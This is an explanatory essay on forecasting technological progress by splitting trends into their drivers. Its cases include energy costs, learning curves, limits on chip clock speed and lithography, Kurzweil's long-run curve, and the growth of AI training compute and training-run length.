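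If the price of coal stays the same, even free power plants could not cut the cost of electricity below 40 percent of its original level, because fuel accounts for that share. Plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Doubling that fraction, which Farmer and Lafond consider a spectacular improvement, would still leave fuel costs at 20 percent of the original total. Splitting the cost into its parts therefore shows which component limits progress and how far the cost can fall, but not when it will reach that limit.

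### A test on inflation

Central banks have a practical interest in whether to forecast prices in total or by category. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, compared three methods:

- forecast each part and add up the results
- forecast the total from its own past values
- forecast the total directly, using past values of both the total and its parts

In theory, a forecaster who knows the true relationships should include the parts in the model of the total. This uses all the information and avoids having to forecast each part's weight, such as food's share of household spending. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the relationships, and each additional variable adds estimation error.

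Hendry and Hubrich tested the methods on consumer prices in the euro area, divided into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. They used monthly data starting in 1992 to make forecasts for 1998 to 2001, basing each forecast only on earlier data.

One month ahead, the most accurate model predicted total inflation directly and included selected past values of its parts, but it was only slightly better than a model of the total alone. Including all five parts gave no advantage. Twelve months ahead, the model that used only the total's own past was the most accurate. Adding up separate forecasts did poorly because unexpected shocks pushed several prices in the same direction, so the errors did not cancel. Twelve-month forecasts from different methods sometimes differed by almost 2 percentage points.

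If the economy changes so that the weights of the parts shift, or the parts start to move together differently, a model that relies on the parts uses outdated relationships. Hendry and Hubrich concluded that such changes favour the simpler model of the total.

In *Combining disaggregate forecasts or combining disaggregate information to forecast an aggregate* (2010), Hendry and Hubrich found that a break at the moment of the forecast changes the accuracy of every method but not their ranking. This makes sense, since none of the methods has data from after the break. The ranking depends on how well each model fits the process and how precisely the forecaster can estimate the model. In simulations, forecasts of the total were more accurate when its model included the parts, and forecasts of US inflation before and after 1984 agreed with the theory.

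Information about parts therefore helps most when the parts behave differently, their relationships are stable and the records are long. When records are short or relationships shift, forecasting from the total's own past values is safer. But these forecasters tested only whether past values of the parts, such as food and energy prices, improve a forecast. They knew of no limit on those prices comparable to the cooling limit of a chip, so their results don't show whether knowing a physical limit improves a forecast.

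### Cost curves for 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares forecasting formulas using annual costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The series are 10 to 39 years long. The paper tests the formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data up to a past year and checking its forecast against what happened next.

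In this work, Moore's law means that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, ties the fall to experience, so that cost drops by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law amounts to a small decomposition:

rate of cost decline = growth of cumulative production × effect of production on cost

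If cumulative production grows 25 percent a year and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls about 7 percent a year. If that growth slows to 10 percent, Wright's law predicts that the decline will slow to 3 percent, while Moore's law still predicts 7. Comparing the two laws therefore tests whether tracking a driver makes forecasts more accurate.

Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. Part of that advantage was artificial, because the law predicts cost from production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The results were close because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the sample, and the two laws make the same prediction when that happens. Production rarely fell, so the data include few cases in which tracking it could have given a warning.

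Another formula, by the economist William Nordhaus, shows that adding drivers can make forecasts worse. It included both time and cumulative production and fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so inaccurate and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. When two drivers have always grown together, the data cannot show how much each contributed, so a forecast that depends on their separate contributions goes wrong once they grow at different rates.

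*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the forecast errors of Moore's law and Wright's law case by case. In the great majority of cases, the two forecasts were both too high or both too low, by similar amounts. Hendry and Clements (2002) explain that a combination of two forecasts can beat both if each captures something the other lacks, or if one is too high and the other too low. Forecasts with such similar errors are unlikely to meet either condition, which limits what a forecaster can gain by averaging them.

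### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong a simple extrapolation is likely to be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model describes cost on a log scale:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The model is called a random walk with drift, where the drift is the average yearly change. Each year starts from wherever the previous year ended, so shocks accumulate, whereas with a trend line, cost returns to the line after a bad year.

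The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is then proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The term τ comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it grows about ninefold.

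To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as expected. They attributed this to the way unusually good or bad years tended to follow one another. After they corrected for this, the errors closely matched the predicted distribution, although actual progress at the longest horizons was somewhat slower than forecast. Forecasts improved with more past data, as they should if drifts are stable.

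The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the size of the correction to fit these same errors. Estimates made directly from the individual cost series gave a much smaller correction, which fitted the errors poorly.

Their forecast for solar panels starts from the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt, which had been falling about 10 percent a year. Their parameters imply a median price of about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95 percent range from 2 cents to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 percent. Without the correction, the same figures give a chance of about 1 percent.

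Such ranges are calibrated if outcomes fall inside them as often as stated. The errors that Farmer and Lafond measured include those caused by breaks in the trends of some of the 53 technologies, so the ranges allow for an average frequency of breaks. But two technologies with the same drift, noise and length of record get the same range, even if one is about to reach a physical limit and the other has decades of progress left.

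### The same method applied to clock frequency

A forecaster could have used this method on processors in 2003, when clock frequency had grown 30 percent a year for 32 years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have noisier trends, and for that growth rate their fitted line gives a typical yearly shock of about 0.22 on a log scale. Extending the trend to 2017 again gives 125 gigahertz, but with a 95 percent range from about 9 to 1,800 gigahertz. Processors in 2017 ran below the bottom of that range. The method would have given about a 0.3 percent chance that clock frequency would be no higher in 2017 than in 2003.

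This miss does not prove that the ranges are badly calibrated. The noise estimate comes from costs rather than clock speeds, and clock speed is a famous example because its trend broke. Even if the ranges are well calibrated, two or three of 53 technologies should fall outside their 95 percent ranges by chance.

The trend in transistor counts didn't break, and extrapolating it gave the opposite result. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell within the predicted ranges. In 2003, a forecaster who applied the same statistical method to both trends would have had no reason to trust one more than the other. The reasons to expect a difference were in the power equation and the physics of leakage, which engineers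 were already discussing.

### Experts and curves in energy

Solar panels are the best-known case of a cost split. Gregory Nemet's *Beyond the learning curve* (2006) attributed 43 percent of the fall in module costs from 1980 to 2001 to larger factories, 30 percent to more efficient modules and 12 percent to cheaper silicon. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik's *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018) applied a different formula to 1980 to 2012. It found that efficiency was the largest single cause, at almost 25 percent, and that economies of scale became more important after 2001. As with processors, a driver's share depends on the period and the formula. Both studies explain past cost reductions, so they don't test whether the split would have improved a forecast.

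Experts can also bring knowledge about drivers into a forecast, since they can consider research results and factory plans that don't yet appear in cost data. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this helps. It compared actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies with earlier expert forecasts and with forecasts generated from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws using data up to various past years.

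The curves were more accurate than the experts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by one of the research centres involved, reports that the curves' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The curves' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were too narrow.

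For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and curves were higher than the actual cost, so both methods underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The six technologies are therefore closer to a single test than to six independent ones. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

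Wind power shows how large such a surprise can be. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind's learning rate averaged 35 to 46 percent over about five years, two to four times the long-term rate. Most experts had not expected this. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that by 2020, experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were half of what they had been in 2015. Extrapolating at the long-term rate would have missed the change too. The error seems to persist, since *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many cost forecasts for solar panels and batteries are still too high.

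The comparison is weaker evidence about decomposition than it may seem, because the experts forecast total cost and left any assumptions about the drivers implicit. A poor expert forecast doesn't show that an explicit formula, with a measured value and a limit for each driver, would have done equally badly.

### Connections between components

Experts may forecast more accurately when the questions are about a technology's parts. One reason comes from a theory of why some technologies improve faster than others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component forces changes in those that depend on it, as a new engine may require a new gearbox.

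In each attempt at innovation, the model picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for every component that depends on it. It keeps the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise discards them.

When every component affects d components, counting itself, the cost of the technology eventually falls as a power of the number of attempts:

cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))

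Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γ is 1 and the components are independent, ten times as many attempts cut the cost tenfold. If each component also affects two others, the same increase in attempts cuts the cost only by a factor of 2.2, because a change now succeeds only if it lowers the combined cost of three components. The number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate at which the cost falls.

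In real designs, some components have many more connections than others. The components that are hardest to improve then make up a growing share of the cost and determine how fast the whole technology improves. If there is just one such bottleneck, the cost changes little for long periods and occasionally drops sharply. These pauses, like those in Intel's chip density, can be mistaken for a break in the trend. Past growth rates of the components may also be misleading, since a bottleneck that made up little of the cost in the early years can dominate it later.

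The model is highly simplified, but *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, an empirical study of many fields of technology, supports its main result that interactions slow progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a case in which a Lotka–Volterra model, which lets trends affect one another's growth, predicted more accurately than Moore's law or S-shaped curves.

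The closest thing to a direct test of forecasts built from parts is a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. They asked experts to rate how complex each component of a technology is and how much it has to be customised for each site, then converted the ratings into learning rates using the record of comparable technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

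This suggests that experts can judge a component's design better than they can guess a future price. But the test covered only three technologies, their costs were already known, and wide ranges overlap with the true values more easily than narrow ones.

The choice of split can also change the forecast. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, even at a fixed learning rate, forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, depend on whether learning is shared across types, regions and cost components or happens separately in each. Suppose two types start with equal cumulative capacity, and then one quadruples while the other stays the same. At a learning rate of 20 percent, shared learning lowers the cost of both by about 26 percent, while separate learning lowers the cost of the first by 36 percent and leaves the second unchanged.

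### Dates and failing drivers

None of these studies scored forecasts of when a trend would break or which driver would fail. Even past breaks can be hard to date from a curve. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six measures of computing, storage and communication, most of them going back to the nineteenth century, and found that growth had sped up in all six. Two straight segments on a log scale, with a break between them, fitted the data about as well as smooth curves, but the extrapolations differed greatly. The team warned that someone who allows for one change of trend has no reason to rule out another.

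For memory chips, the failing driver was at least identifiable. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote a textbook account of DRAM in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. For twenty years, chip capacity quadrupled every three years, a growth factor of 1.59 a year. From 1998 it doubled every two years (1.41 a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (1.19 a year). According to the textbook, growth slowed because the cell that stores a single bit was difficult to manufacture. An engineer who tracked that cell separately might have expected the slowdown, but the textbook account was written afterwards.

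No split of hard drive technology into its drivers would have included the floods that broke its cost trend. The cost of storing a gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat for some years.

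## Why do some trends continue after one of their drivers stops?

Tracking drivers separately can also lead a forecaster to predict a break that never comes. An engineer may correctly see that one driver is close to its limit while other engineers are already replacing it. This has happened so often in computing that some writers trust the aggregate trend more than any study of its drivers.

### Kurzweil's long curve

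The best-known argument for trusting the overall trend is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

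In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limit, and by then the next technology has taken over. In his example from Edge's *One Half an Argument*, engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep a vacuum inside, so they turned to transistors, which work differently. Kurzweil adds that the pressure to find a successor grows as the limit becomes apparent. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the longer trend.

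Kurzweil supports the argument with a small model:

computing power per dollar = a × knowledge

yearly growth in knowledge = b × computing power per dollar

Knowledge then grows exponentially, because its rate of growth is proportional to how much there already is. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up learning, the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises as well.

The model contains no separate technologies, so it cannot show what happens when one stops improving. By assumption, a and b stay the same through every change of technology. The economist Arnold Kling similarly objects that Kurzweil names several possible successors to the flat chip but gives no reason why they should improve at the old rate.

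The historical record is also short. Five technologies provide only four handovers, all from a field that people study because it kept growing. Growth has stopped in other fields. Semiconductor Digest cites airliners, whose speed stopped rising near the speed of sound because flying faster cost too much.

Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach a million billion calculations per second by 2005 and 20 million billion by 2010. On the Linpack benchmark, the fastest machines passed those speeds in 2008 and 2013, so both forecasts were three years too early. He also expected growth to keep accelerating, but growth on the TOP500 list slowed after 2008. The list measures speed, not speed per dollar, so this is only an indirect test.

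### Tuomi's objection

Tuomi doubts that the data show steady exponential growth at all. The price evidence is the most relevant part of this criticism because Kurzweil measures speed per dollar. Economists adjust computer prices for quality by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature, such as a faster processor. By the early 1990s, they had found that adjusted prices fell by 20 to 30 percent a year. That is slower than the 37 percent a year implied by the popular claim that the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

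Tuomi miscalculates the halving times for the measured declines as 32 to 45 months. The correct figures are about 23 to 37 months. The popular claim is still wrong for that period, but by less than Tuomi says.

Later price data partly support Kurzweil. In one series for desktop computers, prices fell 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year from 1989 to 1994, and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. The halving time therefore shortened from 42 months to 16, which is the acceleration he described. But by another estimate, which used a different method, PC prices fell only 17 percent a year between 1995 and 2000. At that rate, prices take about 45 months to halve, almost three times as long as the 16 months in the first series.

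Kurzweil's 2001 essay already answers the rest of Tuomi's criticism, that transistor counts have grown irregularly. He treats transistor counts and feature sizes as only part of what drives progress. Speed per dollar also includes gains from pipelining, caches and parallel processing, so it can grow steadily even when transistor counts don't. This is a fair reply, but it makes his case depend on the disputed price data.

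The evidence supports exponential growth over a century and across several technologies, but not a constant rate that a forecaster could apply to the next ten years. A five-year pause, which would ruin a ten-year plan, barely shows on Kurzweil's chart.

### Where the money goes

Companies tend to spend development money where they expect the cheapest gains. When one driver approaches a limit, they move engineers and money to the others. How much this helps depends on how quickly the returns from those other drivers diminish.

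Suppose performance is the product of three drivers and a company divides its budget equally among them. Each driver's yearly log growth is proportional to the square root of the money spent on it. If one driver stops and the company keeps spending on it, total growth falls by a third. If the company moves that money to the other two drivers, growth falls by 18 percent. To restore the old rate, it would also have to increase its total budget by half.

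Moving money to the remaining drivers can therefore make a break smaller and harder to see, but it doesn't remove the break if returns are diminishing. Full recovery requires a larger budget, a new technology, or a driver that engineers had neglected while easier gains were available. Effort also shifts this way when the scarcest input limits the total, as with the changing shortages in AI chips.

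A shared target helps companies coordinate, and Moore's law gave the chip industry a date to work towards. A new generation of chips needs lenses, light-sensitive chemicals, factory equipment and circuit designs at about the same time, so a supplier gains little by being ready years before the others.

Competition helped sustain Moore's law because firms that fell behind lost out to rivals. Japanese manufacturers developed their 64-kilobit memory chips by improving a proven 16-kilobit design. Many American firms tried more ambitious changes, ran into delays and reached the market almost two years later. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* (2008) calls Moore's law "self-sustaining" because denser chips give engineers better computers and tools for making the next ones.

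Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry, partly because people kept changing what it meant. The 2001 semiconductor roadmap defined it as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term processor forecasts on a doubling every three years. A rule defined so loosely cannot explain the exact pace of progress. However, the roadmap's tables listed specific values for specific years, which suppliers could use to coordinate their work regardless of how Moore's law was defined.

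Setting a target achieves little without a physical means of reaching it. For example, companies missed the roadmap's clock frequency targets by a wide margin because nobody had found a way to keep lowering the voltage.

### The clock-speed pause of the 1980s

Clock frequency had stalled once before. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, reports that the frequency of Intel's new designs rose quickly at first and then flattened in the mid-1980s. It began to rise again when designs changed from nMOS to CMOS circuits, and then nearly doubled every two years.

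In an nMOS circuit, one element always pulls the output toward a high voltage, and a transistor turns on to pull it low. Current flows through both the whole time the output is low. CMOS replaces the always-on element with a transistor of the opposite type, which turns off when the other turns on, so current flows almost only during switching. The resulting drop in power left room for faster clocks and more transistors.

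In 1989, during the pause, Intel predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 megahertz. According to Gelsinger, frequency rose fiftyfold in about a decade, with a factor of 13 from manufacturing and 4 from design. A fiftyfold rise from 33 megahertz in 1990 gives about 1.7 gigahertz, more than six times the forecast figure.

The cause of the recovery is less certain than its size. Gelsinger dates the switch to CMOS to the 1990s, but the voltage history compiled by Horowitz and colleagues implies that manufacturers switched in the 1980s. If so, several years passed before frequency began to rise quickly. Tuomi's figures for desktop computers show clock speeds accelerating only around 1994, and he suggests that more demanding operating systems and office programs may have contributed. CMOS made the later growth possible but may not have been enough to start it.

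### A thicker insulator

The gate insulator is a cleaner case. A transistor's gate and the silicon beneath it form a capacitor, and the gate controls the current better when this capacitor holds more charge per volt:

capacitance per unit area ∝ dielectric constant / thickness

The dielectric constant is a property of the insulating material. For decades manufacturers increased the capacitance by thinning a layer of silicon dioxide, until electrons began to pass through it by tunnelling, a quantum effect that grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner.

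In 2007, manufacturers adopted hafnium-based insulators, whose dielectric constant is several times that of silicon dioxide. Engineers call these high-k materials, after the symbol for the constant. A layer with five times the dielectric constant can be five times as thick and still give the same capacitance, with far less tunnelling. Manufacturers had thinned the layer only to raise its capacitance, so they could use a new material to raise it instead.

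The new insulator did not reduce the other leak, the current through transistors that are switched off, which depends on the threshold voltage. Transistors kept shrinking because the old insulator could be replaced, but the voltage stayed near one volt because the second leak had no such fix. An engineer who listed "leakage" as a single driver would have missed this difference.

### The many deaths of optical lithography

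Optical lithography prints a circuit by projecting the image of a mask through a lens onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructs how experts repeatedly concluded that it was near its end. Their calculations used the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the resist and the optics. In the late 1970s, experts took k₁ to be about 1 and considered 240 nanometres about the shortest practical wavelength. Their value for the aperture came from the depth of focus, the range of heights at which the image stays sharp:

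depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Chip makers wanted the depth of focus to be at least three times the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1, that requirement limits the aperture to about 0.167, which makes the smallest feature 0.24 / 0.167, or 1.44 micrometres. Experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

They had closely examined only the wavelength, and the other two terms changed. Lens makers raised the aperture to 0.43. Chip makers learned to work with a smaller depth of focus, and better resists helped reduce k₁ to 0.8 in production. At the same wavelength of 240 nanometres, these values give a smallest feature of 0.45 micrometres, less than a third of the supposed limit.

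By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to 0.20 micrometres (200 nanometres) and expected a replacement within three to four years. That forecast also failed. According to Semiconductor Digest, manufacturers later used 193-nanometre light to print patterns with a half-pitch of 45 nanometres. Half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and spaces are equally wide.

These forecasts of the end of optical lithography were all wrong. Hardin's *Lasers in lithography* gives the limit that scientists believed in during the 1970s as 1.25 micrometres, which probably comes from the same round of predictions as Henderson's 1.44. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* mentions a 1986 claim that optical lithography was dead. SemiWiki attributes the industry's work on X-ray lithography mainly to a belief that light could not print features below 0.25 micrometres. Burggraaf's *Optical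 lithography to 2000 and beyond* (1999) refers to further "recent predictions of its demise".

| Forecast | Supposed limit | Limit divided by 45 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 1.44 µm | 32 |
| 1986 | none given | |
| Case for X-ray lithography | 0.25 µm | 5.6 |
| 1994 | 0.20 µm | 4.4 |
| Late 1990s | none given | |

That makes four or five rounds of false alarms, depending on whether the case for X-rays and the 1994 forecast count separately, and the real number is probably higher. The 14 nanometres that SemiWiki says light reached is the name of a chip generation, which by then no longer matched the width of a printed line. Measuring the forecasts against that figure would make their errors look much larger than they were.

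Henderson argues that experts mistook current performance for an absolute limit because, after years of small improvements to the same design, they no longer noticed which of their assumptions were habits. The physical limit is much lower. In a single exposure, the half-pitch cannot be smaller than a quarter of the wavelength divided by the aperture, and in air the aperture cannot exceed 1. For 240-nanometre light, the physical limit is therefore 60 nanometres, 24 times smaller than the forecast limit. For 193-nanometre light it is 48 nanometres, and manufacturers got below that by putting water between the lens and the silicon, which allows a larger aperture.

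This differs from Kurzweil's account, in which a new technology takes over. For decades, the proposed successors to optical lithography arrived late or not at all, although IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Burggraaf expected 157-nanometre light to extend the optical method, but quartz lenses become opaque below 193 nanometres. Developers of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses mirrors and 13.5-nanometre light, had aimed for the 45-nanometre generation, but EUV entered mass production about a decade after that. Until then, engineers kept the trend going mainly by improving terms in the old formula that forecasters had treated as fixed.

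These cases don't give a general rate of false alarms, because writers collect failed predictions of this kind but nobody compiles lists of limits that held, such as the one on supply voltage. The cases are still good reason to discount any limit calculated from current practice.

### Throughput and single-thread speed

When clock frequency stalled again in the mid-2000s, designers already had another way to raise performance. In 2001, Gelsinger had recommended putting several processors on one chip, and he expected performance on transaction processing to grow almost in proportion to chip area. He also suggested letting one processor work on several programs at once, which would add about 10 percent more logic and raise throughput, the total work done per second, by more than 30 percent.

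In the same paper, he predicted that processors in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. Processors reached that transistor count but not those clock speeds. Extra cores kept throughput growing, as they did in the supercomputers that Strohmaier and colleagues studied, but they could not restore the earlier growth in single-thread speed.

Many programs can divide only part of their work. If a share s of the work must run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among n cores, then:

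speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

By Amdahl's law, a program that is 10 percent sequential runs 6.4 times faster on 16 cores, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. Extra cores help more when the goal is to process more data in the same time. If the sequential part stays the same size while the rest grows with the number of cores, 16 cores do 14.5 times as much work. The trend therefore continued for a company serving millions of web pages, but not for someone waiting for a single long calculation.

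Trends in the price and capacity of memory chips also diverged. Tuomi cites a price index that fell by about 40 percent a year from 1974 to 1985 but by only 19 percent a year over the next decade. The capacity of the largest chips kept quadrupling every three years during that decade, so someone tracking only capacity would have missed that prices were falling much more slowly.

### Three questions about a substitute

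Before predicting that a failing driver will break the overall trend, a forecaster can ask whether engineers are developing a substitute, whether it improves the same measure, and whether it can be ready in time. The table applies these questions to the cases above.

| Driver near a limit | Substitute | Same measure? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency, 1980s | CMOS circuits | Yes | After a pause |
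| Thinner gate insulator | High-k material | Yes | Yes |
| Optical resolution | Better lenses and resists, immersion | Yes | Yes |
| Supply voltage | None that was practical | | |
| Clock frequency, 2000s | More cores | Throughput only | Yes |

A late substitute can restore the growth rate without making up for the growth missed in the meantime. If a driver that grew 20 percent a year stands still for five years and then resumes its old pace, the total stays at 40 percent of where it would have been. Developers' schedules are a poor guide to when a substitute will arrive, as the delays to EUV show, so evidence that it already works in a factory is more useful than a date on a roadmap.

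Lithographers now face the same questions about EUV itself. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* asked in March 2026 whether any wavelengths are left after it. Researchers are working on still shorter wavelengths, and the Norwegian company Lace Lithography proposes printing with helium atoms instead of light. Both would improve the same measure, but they may not be ready in time because much of the equipment they need does not exist yet. Even if EUV proves to be the last new wavelength, larger apertures and better resists could allow further shrinking by improving the other terms in the Rayleigh criterion. With EUV's 13.5-nanometre light, the quarter-wavelength floor is about 3.4 nanometres at an aperture of 1.

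## Which drivers of AI training compute can keep growing?

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, has grown much faster than processor performance ever did, and it too is a product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for training on Nvidia's H800 GPU. The H800 has the same peak speed as the better-known H100, about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 such chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

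### Growth since 2018

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and defines the frontier as the ten models with the most training compute at any given time. In 2024 it found that growth in the training compute of frontier models had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. It suggested that early developers had been running small experiments and could scale up easily until they needed large dedicated clusters, but it was not confident in this explanation.

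Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 by fitting an exponential trend to each driver. It then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the AI models to see how much the results varied.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of log growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Operations per second per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
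| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | |

The annual growth rates of the three drivers multiply to 3.65, less than the 4.17-fold annual growth in training compute. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data. Developers often disclose one driver and not another, so each trend comes from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

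Utilisation is missing from the table because Epoch had figures for only 22 models. Among those, it grew about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7 percent of the log growth. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so a run at 35 percent can gain less than a factor of three. It could also fall, because developers now do more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and Denain and Wu assume that this uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training.

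The shares depend somewhat on the sample. If it includes only the five largest models at any time, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the measured growth in speed per chip from a factor of 1.4 a year to 1.6.

### If runs stop getting longer

If training time stopped growing and the other two drivers continued, training compute would grow by a factor of 1.69 × 1.41, or about 2.4, each year. It would double every 9.6 months instead of roughly every six. Over three years it would grow about 14-fold, compared with 48-fold if all three drivers continued.

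The size of this slowdown is uncertain because the two estimates of compute growth, 3.65-fold and 4.17-fold a year, differ. Dividing the directly fitted 4.17 by 1.53, the yearly growth in training time, leaves 2.7-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 8.3 months. Epoch AI's figures for language models imply an even milder slowdown. *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the largest language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, and a separate fit for such models puts growth in training time at only 1.4-fold a year. If training time stopped growing, compute would still grow 3.6-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5.

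Developers could also compensate by using more chips. To keep the product at 3.65, they would have to increase the number of chips per run 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold, and would reach any limit on chip supply, power or money sooner.

### How long a run is worth making

There is a good reason to expect training time to stop growing, and it has nothing to do with chips wearing out. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting early leaves more time for training. Starting late gives access to better chips and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts L years before the deadline achieves

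useful compute per dollar ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The exponential term is the penalty for using technology that is L years old by the deadline. The expression is largest when L = 1/g, so a run longer than that achieves less by the deadline than one that starts later and lasts 1/g years.

In 2025 Epoch AI applied this formula with updated rates. It estimated that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that chips delivered 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. So:

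L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90 percent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training time keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, the largest language models would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Most of that uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. At sixfold a year, the limit falls to 5.7 months, and at twofold, it rises to 12. Algorithmic progress limits one of the terms in the formula for training compute without being a term itself, much as supply voltage limited clock frequency.

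The limit is also soft. By the same formula, a twelve-month run gets only about 6 percent less from each dollar than the ideal 8.6-month run, and even a run of twice the ideal length gets only 26 percent less. A developer with a good reason to train for a year could therefore do so, and growth in training time is more likely to slow gradually than to stop in a particular month.

Epoch's 2025 estimate leaves out growing budgets, on the grounds that a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to their original article in which developers can add chips but must keep the algorithm they started with. Growing budgets shorten the ideal run in this case, because much of the computing happens late, when the algorithm is out of date. With their 2022 growth rates, the limit is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 if budget growth is ignored. With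 the 2025 rates and training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch now estimates, the same equation gives a little over six months. If runs kept lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they would have reached that length in 2026.

### Do developers behave this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a 2023 student project at Harvard, tested the theory on 95 training runs and found that the longest had lasted six months. That was consistent with every version of the limit except the shortest, which was then 5.4 months. But the developers clearly hadn't been choosing run lengths to get the most computing per dollar. The average run used a GPU that was two and a half years out of date, and members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they gave little thought to delaying a run until better hardware arrived.

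New chips also arrive every year or two rather than continuously, so delaying a short run by a month usually gains nothing. And a company keeps its chips after a run ends, which makes it cheaper to use many of them briefly. Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that developers don't need to calculate anything because those who happen to train for about the right time will produce the largest models. That is a reasonable argument for an upper limit on run length, but it doesn't justify forecasting that runs will lengthen until they reach it.

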